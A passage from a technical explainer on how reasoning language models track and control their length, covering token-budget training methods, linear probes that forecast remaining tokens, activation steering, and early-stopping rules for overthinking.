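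The reinforcement learning started with budgets of 6,000 tokens and moved down to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, because the researchers expected short complete answers to be harder to write. A final phase mixed all four. They then tested the model on budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens. As a backstop, they used budget forcing, which cut off any trace that reached its limit and gave the model 50 more tokens to state an answer.

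On two of the three sets of maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the models they started from. The smaller one also beat ThinkPrune, an earlier method that trains for short reasoning without markers, by 5.7 points. On the hardest set, AIME 2024, the markers made little difference. The small model scored 16.3% with a budget of 2,000 tokens, against 14.8% for the original, and the two tied at 28.9% with a budget of 10,000.

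On MATH-500, the share of the small model's answers that finished naturally within the budget shows what each stage of training contributed.

| Stage of reinforcement learning | Finished within 2,000 | Finished within 4,000 | Finished within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets of 6,000 only | 47.0% | 67.8% | 85.6% |
| 6,000, then 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
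| Down to 2,000, then mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% |

Training only on budgets of 4,000 tokens or less still raised the share of answers that finished within 10,000 tokens from 85.6% to 98.6%. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to reason more briefly in general, which makes any limit easier to meet. The last row also supports this explanation, since mixing the longer budgets back in made the model worse at staying within 2,000 tokens. If the model had relied only on the markers to control its length, training on other budgets should have mattered less.

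The markers probably had an effect too. Among answers that finished within the limit, ThinkPrune's often stopped well short of it, while BudgetThinker's used more of the available tokens. A general tendency toward short answers would not explain this difference.

### A model that writes its own count

Seed-OSS, ByteDance's family of open models with 36 billion parameters, lets users set a token budget. As the model reasons, it writes short reports in its reasoning trace on how much of the budget it has used. In an example with a budget of 512 from ByteDance Seed's *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn* (2025), the first report is "I have used 129 tokens, and there are 383 tokens remaining for use." The next two reports give 254 and 119 tokens remaining, and in the last the model writes that it has used up the budget and will begin its answer. ByteDance trained the model heavily on budgets that are multiples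 of 512 and recommends those values. For budgets below 512, it recommends using 0 instead, which makes the model answer without reasoning.

BudgetThinker's markers come from software that counts tokens exactly, but Seed-OSS's model card describes its reports as the model's own estimates. In ByteDance Seed's *Update readme, chat_template*, the template that prepares a conversation for the model writes a report itself only when the budget is 0. For other budgets, it sets the interval between reports, such as 1,024 tokens for budgets of 8,192 and 16,384.

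Written reports of token use make counting easier, as markers every 100 words do, because the model only has to add what it has written since the last report. But an error in one report carries over into all the later ones. In every report in ByteDance's example, the used and remaining tokens add up to exactly 512, which shows that the model can subtract but not that its count of used tokens is accurate.

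A published transcript allows a rough check of the token counts that Seed-OSS reports. In the *Seed-OSS-36B Usage Guide* from vLLM, a program for running language models, Seed-OSS solves a school problem about selling eggs on a budget of 512 tokens. Its first report gives 138 tokens used after 38 words of reasoning, which would normally take about 50 tokens. That figure is nearly three times too high unless it includes text outside the trace, such as the question, which it may. The next report gives 122 more tokens after a further 82 words, which is about right if the count includes the tokens in the first report itself.

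The numbers in both transcripts rise by 122 to 138 tokens from one report to the next. A model could produce these numbers by learning that reports come at regular intervals and adding roughly one interval each time, without tracking how much it has written. Two transcripts are too few to show whether Seed-OSS does this. The model card shows how test scores change with the budget, improving on hard maths and coding problems and fluctuating on simpler tasks, but it gives no error rate for the reports. Measuring that error rate would be simple, since anyone who runs the model can count the tokens exactly.

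### Separating a count from a display or a habit

A model that finishes within its token budget could be reading a displayed number, keeping an internal count, or following a shorter style of reasoning chosen at the start. The training methods differ in which of these they make possible.

| Method | How the model learns B | Where S comes from | What ends the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | It doesn't need to | Outside counter | Software |
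| Length Value Model | It doesn't need to | Outside counter | Software's choice of tokens |
| L1 | Prompt | Nothing supplied | The model |
| BudgetThinker | Prompt | Markers from an outside counter | The model, with a forced end as backstop |
| Seed-OSS | Budget setting | The model's own reports | The model |

Wen and colleagues tested what the displayed markers contribute by comparing four versions of their small model on MATH-500. One had no markers and relied on the reward alone to control length, one had markers every 50 tokens, one had them every 250 tokens, and one had the usual eight. The version with eight markers did best. Markers every 250 tokens beat markers every 50, perhaps because frequent interruptions disturb the reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the gap between written and requested length closed faster and more steadily with markers than without.

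Markers that show the remaining budget therefore help a model learn to budget in a way that the reward alone does not. But the version without markers appears to have been trained separately, so the comparison leaves open whether the finished model depends on them. One test would be to insert the "one eighth left" marker into the finished model's output at token 500 of a 2,000-token budget. A model that relies on the markers would wrap up early, while one that keeps its own count or has a fixed habit of brevity would carry on much as before. Wen and colleagues do not report such a test.

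L1 isn't shown how many tokens it has used, so it must control length by counting internally, adjusting its style, or both. The evidence is mixed. A count of tokens should work equally well on any subject, yet L1's average error rose from 3% on maths to 41% on general knowledge. It may have learned how long a maths solution of a certain thoroughness tends to be. But the errors on general knowledge were largest at the longest targets, where the model may have run out of useful things to write rather than lost count. The 500 extra training steps roughly halved the average error on both kinds of non-maths question. If those steps used the same maths problems, as seems likely, some of what L1 learned was not specific to maths.

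The change in L1's vocabulary is good evidence that style plays a part. A model prompted with "Think for 512 tokens" can plan from the start to skip its checks, and one prompted with 3,600 can plan to include them, without counting tokens along the way. Changing style need not reduce quality, since L1 was up to 10% more accurate than the models it started from when both wrote short traces of the same length. But Aggarwal and Welleck's vocabulary analysis compares whole traces, so it doesn't show whether the model adjusts its plan as it goes.

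Inserting text into L1's reasoning trace would help to show whether the model tracks its length or follows a plan it made at the start. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens and an experimenter adds 500 tokens of harmless repetition halfway through the trace. A model that tracks its length would shorten the rest of its reasoning and still finish near 2,000 tokens, while a model that follows its initial plan would finish near 2,500. Aggarwal and Welleck report no experiment of this kind.

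## Reading remaining length from a model's activations

L1's answers alone do not show whether it tracks its length or follows a plan. Researchers can also look for a count in the thousands of activations that each layer of a model computes for every token.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

r̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

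Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one token, b is a constant and r̂ is the estimate of the tokens remaining. To train the probe, a researcher collects many finished answers, records how many tokens followed each position, and adjusts the probe's weights until its estimates are close to the true numbers. The language model does not change. A real probe has thousands of weights, but in a small example with activations of 3 and 1, weights of 100 and −40 and a constant of 40, the estimate is 300 − 40 + 40 = 300, which would be right for the pencil problem at token 400.

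A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it can predict the remaining length, that information was already there in a fairly direct form. A more complex predictor might instead work out the length from other information in the activations. Linear probes can also predict many other quantities, including whether an answer is correct.

### Forecasting the length of an answer

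In July 2026, Merzouk and colleagues, from the Montreal institute Mila and the non-profit LawZero, published a broad test of this method. Their target was

r_t = T − t

where T is the length of the whole answer and t is the number of tokens written so far. This is R for one recorded answer, so at token 400 of a 700-token answer it is 300.

They trained two probes. The first predicted T from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The second predicted r_t from the activations at each token of the answer.

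A probe could get a low error just by guessing a typical length, so the researchers compared both probes with the median length, the best single guess for a given set of answers. They also compared the second probe with a countdown that started from the first probe's forecast and subtracted one for every token written. If the second probe beats the countdown, the activations must gain information about length while the model writes.

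The main tests used three ordinary chat models, rather than reasoning models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Two of the seven datasets were synthetic tasks in which the model counted up to a number or down from it. The other five contained school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia (TriviaQA). The researchers did not test Mistral on trivia, which left 20 combinations of model and dataset.

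These are the average errors for Llama, in tokens:

| Dataset | Median, before the answer | First probe | Median, during the answer | Countdown | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150 | 30 | 118 | 30 | 34 |
| Counting down | 150 | 5 | 118 | 5 | 4 |
| School maths | 59 | 42 | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| Competition maths | 166 | 115 | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| Multiple choice | 204 | 117 | 172 | 123 | 124 |
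| Reasoning problems | 212 | 142 | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| Trivia | 58 | 44 | 61 | 61 | 50 |

The first probe beat the median in all 20 combinations. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of the median's. On school maths, the error for Llama was 42 tokens, which is close to the best possible because the lengths of answers to the same question vary by about 35 tokens.

The second probe also beat the median in all 20 combinations. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them and lost by more than a token in five. In most cases, then, the activations contain a forecast that improves as the answer develops, although the countdown had an exact token count from software. The larger Qwen3-32B gave a similar result on school maths, with an error of 33 tokens against 86 for the median.

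In these models, the forecast is only a pattern in the activations that an observer has to extract. A diffusion language model drafts every position of its answer at once and then revises the draft in steps, which makes its forecast easier to see. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model had marked every position beyond 55 as empty with near certainty, and the final answer took 50 tokens.

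### What else the probe could be reading

In one of several checks on their result, Merzouk and colleagues trained copies of the second probe on scrambled targets. On school maths, these copies did barely better than predicting the median, with errors of about 67 tokens against 34.5 for the real probe in the same run. So the probe's success depends on a real link between activations and remaining length.

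That link could arise without the model forecasting length in any rich sense. On school maths, a prediction based only on the prompt's length and words cut the median's error by 8 tokens, while the first probe cut it by 16. About half of the probe's advantage before the answer starts could therefore come from regularities such as long questions getting long answers. The other half might come from an estimate of the answer's length or of the question's difficulty.

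Probes transferred unevenly between datasets. A probe that measures length in general should at least beat the median baseline on a new dataset. Probes trained on natural-language data did so in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on the counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28.

Probes can fail to transfer even between tasks that look almost identical. Llama's probe for counting down had an error of 4 tokens on its own task and 184 on counting up, worse than the median baseline's 118. This is probably because you can work out how much is left from the number just written when counting down from 300 to 0, but not when counting up to a target. A probe can learn to read that number without learning anything about length. School maths was the hardest dataset to transfer to, and only 2 of 6 probes from other natural-language datasets beat the median on it.

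The researchers also excluded answers that reached the 1,024-token cap, because their full length is unknown. For Llama, this removed under 0.5% of answers to school maths problems, about 15% for competition maths and over 30% for the long reasoning problems. The results therefore apply only to answers that ended on their own before the cap, and many reasoning traces are much longer.

### The jump at "Wait"

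Unlike a countdown, the second probe's estimate can rise as well as fall. Merzouk and colleagues looked at what happens to the estimate when a model writes "Wait", which often comes before it takes back something it has just written. They used Qwen3-4B because the better models rarely needed to correct themselves on school maths. Llama never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 answers.

Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 answers. The probe's estimate of remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average at that word, and it rose in 95% of cases. At 5,500 control positions, matched for place in the answer and for the probe's error on that answer, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens on average. "Wait" had the largest average increase of the 7,938 distinct tokens in these answers.

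The probe's estimate may have risen at "Wait" because the model had found an error and revised its forecast, or because the probe had learned that a long stretch of text tends to follow that word, whatever the model is about to do. The control positions were matched for place but not for word, so they cannot separate the two explanations. The Length Value Model's forecasts also jumped at "wait".

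The size of the jumps would be more informative. If the activations reflect the work ahead, the estimate should rise more before a long recheck than before a short one. In one answer that the researchers picked as an illustration, the estimate rose at "Wait" from 71 to 277 tokens, which was far too small a rise because 802 tokens remained.

### Progress through long reasoning traces

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested reasoning models on much longer traces. They had three small models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, write a reasoning trace for each of about 25,000 maths problems. They then divided every trace into ten equal parts and trained a linear probe to predict which tenth a token came from.

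On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probes were right 31% of the time for DeepScaleR, 30% for Qwen3-0.6B and 36% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% for guessing. On longer traces held out of training, the best results fell to 14%, 25% and 21%, respectively. For DeepScaleR, the probes were only slightly better than guessing on these longer traces, where a forecast would be most useful.

A probe for progress is also a less direct guide to R than it seems. If a model has written S tokens and is a fraction p of the way through, the number remaining is

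R = S · (1 − p) / p

After 1,000 tokens, a trace that is 30% complete has about 2,333 tokens left, and one that is 40% complete has 1,500. An error of 10 percentage points in estimated progress here changes the forecast of remaining length by more than 800 tokens.

Some of the signal probably comes from position alone, since a token near the start of any trace is likely to be in its first tenth. The researchers compared their probes with simple rules that divide the current position by an average trace length. On new problems, the best probe for Qwen3-0.6B missed the true progress by 19 percentage points and the rules missed by 23 to 24, so the probe's advantage over the rules was smaller than its advantage over random guessing.

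### Changing the activations

Steering is one way to test whether a model uses a quantity that a probe can read. Researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Merzouk and colleagues used the weights of their second probe as the direction:

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the activations at one layer, w is the probe's weights for that layer, ‖w‖ is the norm of w, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. On 1,319 school maths problems, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 24 with α = −8 shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and α = +8 lengthened it to 283. Answer length changed steadily for values of α in between.

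The same method worked badly elsewhere in the network. At layer 16, α = +4 made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token cap, and the researchers chose layer 24 after trying all three layers. They did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct. They also did not try adding random directions of the same size, so the experiment does not show that the effect is specific to the probe's direction. They conclude that a usable signal is not necessarily one the model uses.

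Steering also works on reasoning models, and one experiment suggests how it might change length. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained probes to predict the length of the reasoning trace from activations at its start. Across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the true lengths at over 0.8. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for easy maths problems from the average for hard ones and used the difference as a steering direction.

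Adding this direction made reasoning traces longer, and subtracting it made them shorter and usually less accurate. The length of the final answer hardly changed. Adding the direction worked largely by making the model less likely to write the end-of-thinking token, and subtracting it did the opposite. Budget forcing controls the same token from outside the model. Since the direction came from comparing hard and easy problems, it may well represent difficulty, which then affects when the model stops without any estimate of a number of tokens.

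Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, steered models' activations along a direction that represents progress through the reasoning trace and measured the effect under hard token caps. With a cap of 512 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 36 competition maths problems unsteered, 53 when the prompt asked it to be concise, 100 with steering, and 148 with both. In one case, the unsteered model repeated itself for more than 2,048 tokens on a problem about seating eight people at a table, while the steered model answered correctly after 806 tokens of reasoning.

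These are large practical gains, and Eisenstadt and colleagues take them as evidence that the model uses the progress signal to control its reasoning. But they made the change in the last layer, after all the attention steps, where it can only affect the choice of the next token. Making words that usually appear late in a trace more likely would shorten the reasoning even if the model never used a progress signal of its own.

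Steering also has limits as a way to lengthen reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports smooth control of length at moderate strengths, with little effect on accuracy. At higher strengths, the model began to repeat itself, so the extra tokens added no further reasoning.

Removing a signal is a more direct test of whether a model relies on it than adding to it. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues found a pattern in the activations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that makes one full turn over a reasoning trace. When they disabled the attention components that contribute most to the pattern, the models wrote much longer answers, as you would expect if it helped them stop. However, replacing the pattern with an artificial version that turned at a constant speed made the reasoning collapse. The researchers think the same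 activations also hold numbers from the calculation, so disabling components may have damaged more than the models' ability to track their position.

### An internal counter in detail

The clearest case of a language model that keeps a count and uses it concerns characters. As described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text by tracking the characters used, the line width and the characters left. Gurnee and colleagues worked out most of the steps:

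1. The model's representation of each token includes its length in characters.
2. Several attention components look back to the last line break. Together they estimate the characters since then, roughly as the number of tokens times an average of four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short words. The next layer sharpens the estimate.
3. The model measures the width of earlier lines in a similar way and stores it at the line breaks.
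4. Other attention components compare the two numbers. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and together they give the characters remaining.
5. The model compares this with the length of the word it is about to write, and starts a new line if the word will not fit.

The character count is approximate, with a typical error of about 5 characters when a probe reads it from an early layer. The model represents the count as a curve that twists through about six dimensions, although a linear probe explains 98.5% of its variation. If the 150 different counts lay on a straight line, neighbouring values would be hard to tell apart. The first probes worked poorly because they targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

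Several experiments show that the model uses this count. Deleting the six or so dimensions that hold it made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected other tokens, and the researchers compared this with deleting random dimensions. Swapping in the average activations for a different count changed the count and moved the line breaks. The researchers also predicted a mistake from the fact that some of the counting components respond to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose interfered with those components and disrupted the line break. A few other code-like symbols also disrupted it, but most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

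No study has traced the number of remaining tokens through a reasoning model in this detail, and doing so would probably be harder. The character count restarts at every line break, while a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens without a comparable reset. Knowing R would also require the model to forecast the rest of its reasoning, whereas breaking a line requires looking only one word ahead.

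### What the model can report

A model that has usable information about its length may not be able to state it when asked, but training can change this. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fine-tuned their three models to write a percentage into the reasoning trace at the end of each segment, like a progress bar. The best of them, Qwen3-4B, was off by an average of 16 percentage points on maths problems.

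Chance explains only a small part of that error, so most of it was avoidable in principle. When the researchers stopped traces from the original Qwen3-4B at various points and had the model continue each one eight times, the implied progress varied by less than 3 points on average.

They also addressed the problem, raised by Seed-OSS's reports, that a model can write plausible figures by adding a regular amount to the last one. During training they hid up to half of the earlier reports, which forced the model to rely on something else. This cut Qwen3-4B's error from 23 points to 16. When they then removed all earlier reports from the text, its error on a sample of traces was 17 points, compared with 18 when the reports were kept. The model therefore did not depend on copying the previous figure forward.

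Being able to report a length does little by itself to help a model control it. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) trained four small models to count the words in their own answers and then tested them on *LIFEBench*. Their scores barely changed, going from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. The counting practice helped only after the models also had reinforcement learning that rewarded them for hitting a target length. Models trained both ways scored about 4 points higher on average than models that had only the reinforcement learning.

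In the same study, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B could read an answer's length at its last token from the second layer onwards, so the model's activations contained something close to S. Ordinary models of this kind still miss their length targets by wide margins. A probe can decode a quantity that the model neither acts on nor reports accurately, so these three abilities need separate tests. A probe with good baselines tests whether the quantity can be decoded, an intervention on the activations tests whether the model acts on it, and checking the model's answer to a direct question tests whether it reports the quantity accurately.

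### Why a forecast of R does not contain the limit

A model's activations depend only on its fixed weights and the text so far, so they can't reflect a hard cap that isn't stated in the prompt. At token 400 of the pencil problem, even a perfect probe for R would predict 300 remaining tokens whether or not the answer fits under the cap.

A probe could find B if the prompt stated it, just as Gurnee and colleagues found the line width in a model that had seen earlier lines. Merzouk and colleagues do not claim that their probes find B. They trained the probes only on answers that ended naturally, and they note that their results do not show whether a model can tell that it will overrun.

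An operator's serving software, which has B and S, could still combine them with such a probe's estimate of R to decide when to tell the model to wrap up or when to end its reasoning early.

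## Experiments that stop reasoning early

Software that ends a reasoning trace early has to forecast R, the number of tokens still to come, and judge whether those tokens would improve the answer. The pencil trace, for example, ends by checking the rounding a second time. If the first check was right, the second costs time and money without changing the answer. Researchers call reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer "overthinking".

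### When more tokens are worth their cost

The rule behind early stopping is to keep reasoning while the expected gain in accuracy is worth the extra tokens. Suppose software pauses the pencil trace every 100 tokens and computes the chance that an answer given at that point would be right. Suppose also that the operator allows 100 more tokens only if they would raise that chance by at least 5 percentage points.

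| Tokens written | Chance the current answer is right | Gain from the last 100 tokens | Chance minus cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | | 25 |
| 200 | 55% | 25 points | 45 |
| 300 | 80% | 25 points | 65 |
| 400 | 93% | 13 points | 73 |
| 500 | 96% | 3 points | 71 |
| 600 | 97% | 1 point | 67 |

The last column subtracts 5 points for every 100 tokens. It peaks at 400 tokens, because the next 100 would add 3 points and subtract 5.

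A simpler rule is to stop once the chance of being right passes a threshold. A threshold of 90% also stops this trace at 400 tokens, and one of 95% would let it run to 500. But a threshold doesn't account for what further reasoning would achieve. For example, two traces on harder problems might each have a 30% chance of being right after 100 tokens. One is about to find the right method and will reach 95% within 300 more tokens, a gain of 65 points for a penalty of 15. The other is going in circles and will stay at 30%. A 90% threshold lets both continue, and the second runs until something else stops it. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best fixed threshold can be worse than the best stopping rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the software has the exact chance of being right.

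A good rule therefore compares the answer available now with the answer that more reasoning would give. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, set this out precisely. Let π be the chance that an answer forced now would be right, Φ the chance that the final answer will be right if the model carries on, K the number of extra tokens expected and λ the price of one token. Continuing to the end is better than stopping now if

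Φ − π > λK

At token 400 of the pencil problem, π is 93%. If the model would have a 97% chance of being right after finishing its 650 tokens of reasoning, the gain is 4 points and the penalty for the 250 extra tokens is 12.5 points, so it should stop. K is R without the final answer, because the model has to write the answer either way. Budget awareness supplies only K. The rule also needs the model's chance of being right now and its chance after finishing, and a model could count its tokens perfectly without knowing either.

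A forecast of Φ alone is not enough to decide whether to stop reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two traces that both have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping helps the first trace and hurts the second. Tracking the forecast over time does not help either, because an accurate forecast already averages over everything that more reasoning might do. Its expected change is therefore zero, whether continuing would help or harm.

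Ehab and colleagues built a small add-on that follows the full rule. At the end of each paragraph, it uses the model's activations to compute a probability of stopping. They trained it on traces that they had interrupted after every paragraph to see whether the model could already answer correctly. On school maths, it cut the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, from 1,219 tokens to 496, while accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. A probe with a fixed threshold used 724 tokens and scored 87.5%. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, the add-on cut token use by only 7%.

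### Reading whether an answer is right

A running system does not have the true value of π, so it has to estimate it. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to make this estimate from a model's activations. A long trace usually states several answers, so the researchers split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong, and they recorded the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of the piece. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one often worked just as well.

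They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probe for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.84 on competition maths. Its confidence was also within about 3 percentage points of the true share of right answers, on average, so an operator could read a score of 0.9 as roughly a 90% chance that the answer was right. But the same probe's confidence was off by 28 points on AIME problems, and its AUC was 0.63 on logic puzzles, so a threshold that is safe on one kind of problem could stop a model far too early on another.

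The probes could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. Accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece, about 69% halfway through and about 65% a tenth of the way in. These figures are hard to interpret because roughly 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would score about the same. But the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers in training, and AUC, which a probe cannot raise by always predicting "right", also improved closer to the answer.

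Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping by cutting each recorded trace at the first answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the 8-billion-parameter model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on competition maths was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% with a threshold of 0.8 and a similar number of tokens. Gemini had already located the answers in these traces, so a live service would need its own way of finding them.

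The researchers conclude that the model holds information about whether its answers are right but does not use it efficiently. The saved tokens support this, since a program that read the information could stop the reasoning sooner without harm. The model may still make some use of the information, because traces do end by themselves.

### Detecting when reasoning becomes redundant

*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for the point where a trace passes from productive to redundant reasoning, defined as the end of the first correct solution. GPT-4o marked that point in recorded traces on competition maths. In a first test on 61 traces, a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's activations distinguished the 20 tokens before the point from the 20 after it with 85.9% accuracy.

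Such a probe could succeed merely because redundant tokens come later, or because solutions end with stock phrases such as "therefore, the answer is". The researchers checked both possibilities:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 85.9% |
| Position and trace length only | 50.3% |
| Activations with position information removed | 86.4% |
| Activations, with each trace given another trace's boundary | 48.5% |
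| Words and word pairs only | 63.4% |
| Activations with word information removed | 84.6% |

Position explains none of the result, and wording explains only a little. Another comparison looked at the ends of correct and incorrect solutions, which use similar phrases. The probe's average score was 0.80 after correct solutions and 0.36 after incorrect ones. In 11 traces where the model first failed and then succeeded, a probe trained to separate the two kinds of ending had an AUC of 0.85. The sample is small, but the comparison holds the problem and the writing style constant.

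The full detector has at most 0.25% as many parameters as the model it monitors, and it scores every token. When the score passes 0.5, software goes back to the nearest sentence end, discards the rest and tells the model to give its final answer. Because 273 of the 284 training traces were right the first time, the detector could learn to treat every second attempt as redundant. Wang and colleagues therefore added artificial traces in which a wrong attempt comes before a right one. On 15 real traces with a successful self-correction, the software then cut 13.3% too early, down from 66.7%.

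Across five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and five question sets, the method shortened answers by 28% to 77%, and accuracy equalled or beat that of full reasoning in 22 of 25 cases. On two of the models, keeping the same amount of reasoning but cutting at a fixed or random point instead lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 19.6 percentage points. The detector also removed 21.6% of the tokens from a Qwen3-8B version of L1-Max without changing its accuracy on 40 problems, so training with a length limit had evidently left unnecessary text in that model's traces.

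Checking a correct solution is redundant only in hindsight, because the model can't be sure the solution is correct. To measure the value of the first check, the researchers retrained the detector to allow it. Output grew by 36.6% and accuracy rose by a quarter of a percentage point.

### How often more reasoning does harm

Overthinking wastes tokens, but it could also make a model abandon a right answer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens to a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found 379 points where the model had a correct answer to a competition maths problem, and let it continue four times from each. On average, it lost the answer in 3.6% of continuations, and at 348 of the points it kept the answer all four times. Most of the losses came from a few problems.

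This leaves little accuracy for early stopping to recover. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a perfect stopping rule, using the answer key to cut each trace at its best checkpoint, would gain 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, while saving 39% of the tokens. None of the realistic rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. ROM's accuracy gains look larger, at up to 9.5 points, but the largest comes from only 70 questions, and the error ranges for full and shortened reasoning overlap.

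Reports that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer often come from comparing different sets of traces. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues found this effect in six models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept going became more accurate, which raised the figure by 8.5 points, but traces on easier problems finished and left the group, which lowered it by 16.8 points.

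*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also reports that gains shrank as budgets grew and turned negative beyond 12,000 tokens. Easy problems did best at around 1,500 tokens, while hard ones kept improving up to about 8,000. Selection is a less likely explanation here because the experiment used budget forcing to test each problem at every budget. The harm may come from forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped, which is different from letting it reason until it stops on its own.

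Zhou and colleagues also inserted a false hint at 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer. The hint claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the hint. A program that judged only the current answer could have stopped the model right after the hint, when its answer was usually wrong.

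### Short budgets and traces that never finish

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* used budget forcing to hold DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of thinking on 200 problems from each of three sets, and compared the results with a run capped at 10,000 tokens. The minimum sufficient budget is the smallest one at which the model reaches 95% of its accuracy in the 10,000-token run and stays there at all higher budgets.

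| Problems | Accuracy with the 10,000-token ceiling | Minimum sufficient budget |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.0% | 256 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 62.5% | 256 |
| AIME | 59.5% | none |

The figure of 256 tokens for MATH-500 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 256 to 4,096. Both figures also count only the thinking, and a model can go on reasoning in its answer. Ehab and colleagues saw the same 7-billion-parameter model do this when they ended its thinking very early and left it free to write. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle stage of reasoning in which less thinking produces a longer answer, as if the model were compensating. So these problems probably need more than 256 tokens.

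Of the 200 traces on AIME, 113 finished on their own after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those were correct. The other 87 were still unfinished at 10,000 tokens. They used about 65% of all the tokens, but only 11.5% of them were correct. Harder problems were more likely to go unfinished, but difficulty, measured by a problem's position in the competition, explained less than a fifth of the variation.

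Some of these traces might have finished with a higher token cap or different sampling settings. The experiment used the most likely next token at every step, which DeepSeek advises against because it encourages repetition. When Zhou and colleagues sampled tokens randomly, as DeepSeek recommends, and raised the cap on competition maths from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of unfinished traces dropped from 44% to 11%.

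Software that could spot the traces that will never finish could end them early. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens into each AIME trace. At 50 tokens, the probe's AUC was 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a predictor that used only surface signs, such as repeated phrases and uncertainty about the next word. The probe's average lead across the nine points was 0.035, which could be chance (p = 0.063). The scoring also reversed any ranking that came out backwards, which tends to push the scores of useless predictors above 0.5. A probe this weak would end many traces that were going to succeed. The evidence that a probe can spot traces that will never finish is thus much weaker than the evidence that it can judge an answer once the model has one.

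### When reasoning and answer share one limit

In these experiments, the model always got room to answer after its thinking stopped. An ordinary hard cap covers both together, so a long trace can use up the space for the answer. This is what Nie and colleagues call the coupling tax, and it explains why Qwen3-8B did so much worse with reasoning than without it under a cap of 512 tokens. They break the accuracy of reasoning down as

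accuracy = F · a + (1 − F) · c

where F is the share of traces that finish within the cap, a is the accuracy of those traces and c is the accuracy of the ones cut off. At 512 tokens this gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, which is 56.9%, as observed. If a and c stayed the same, 91% of traces would have to finish for reasoning to match the 93.1% that the model got by answering directly.

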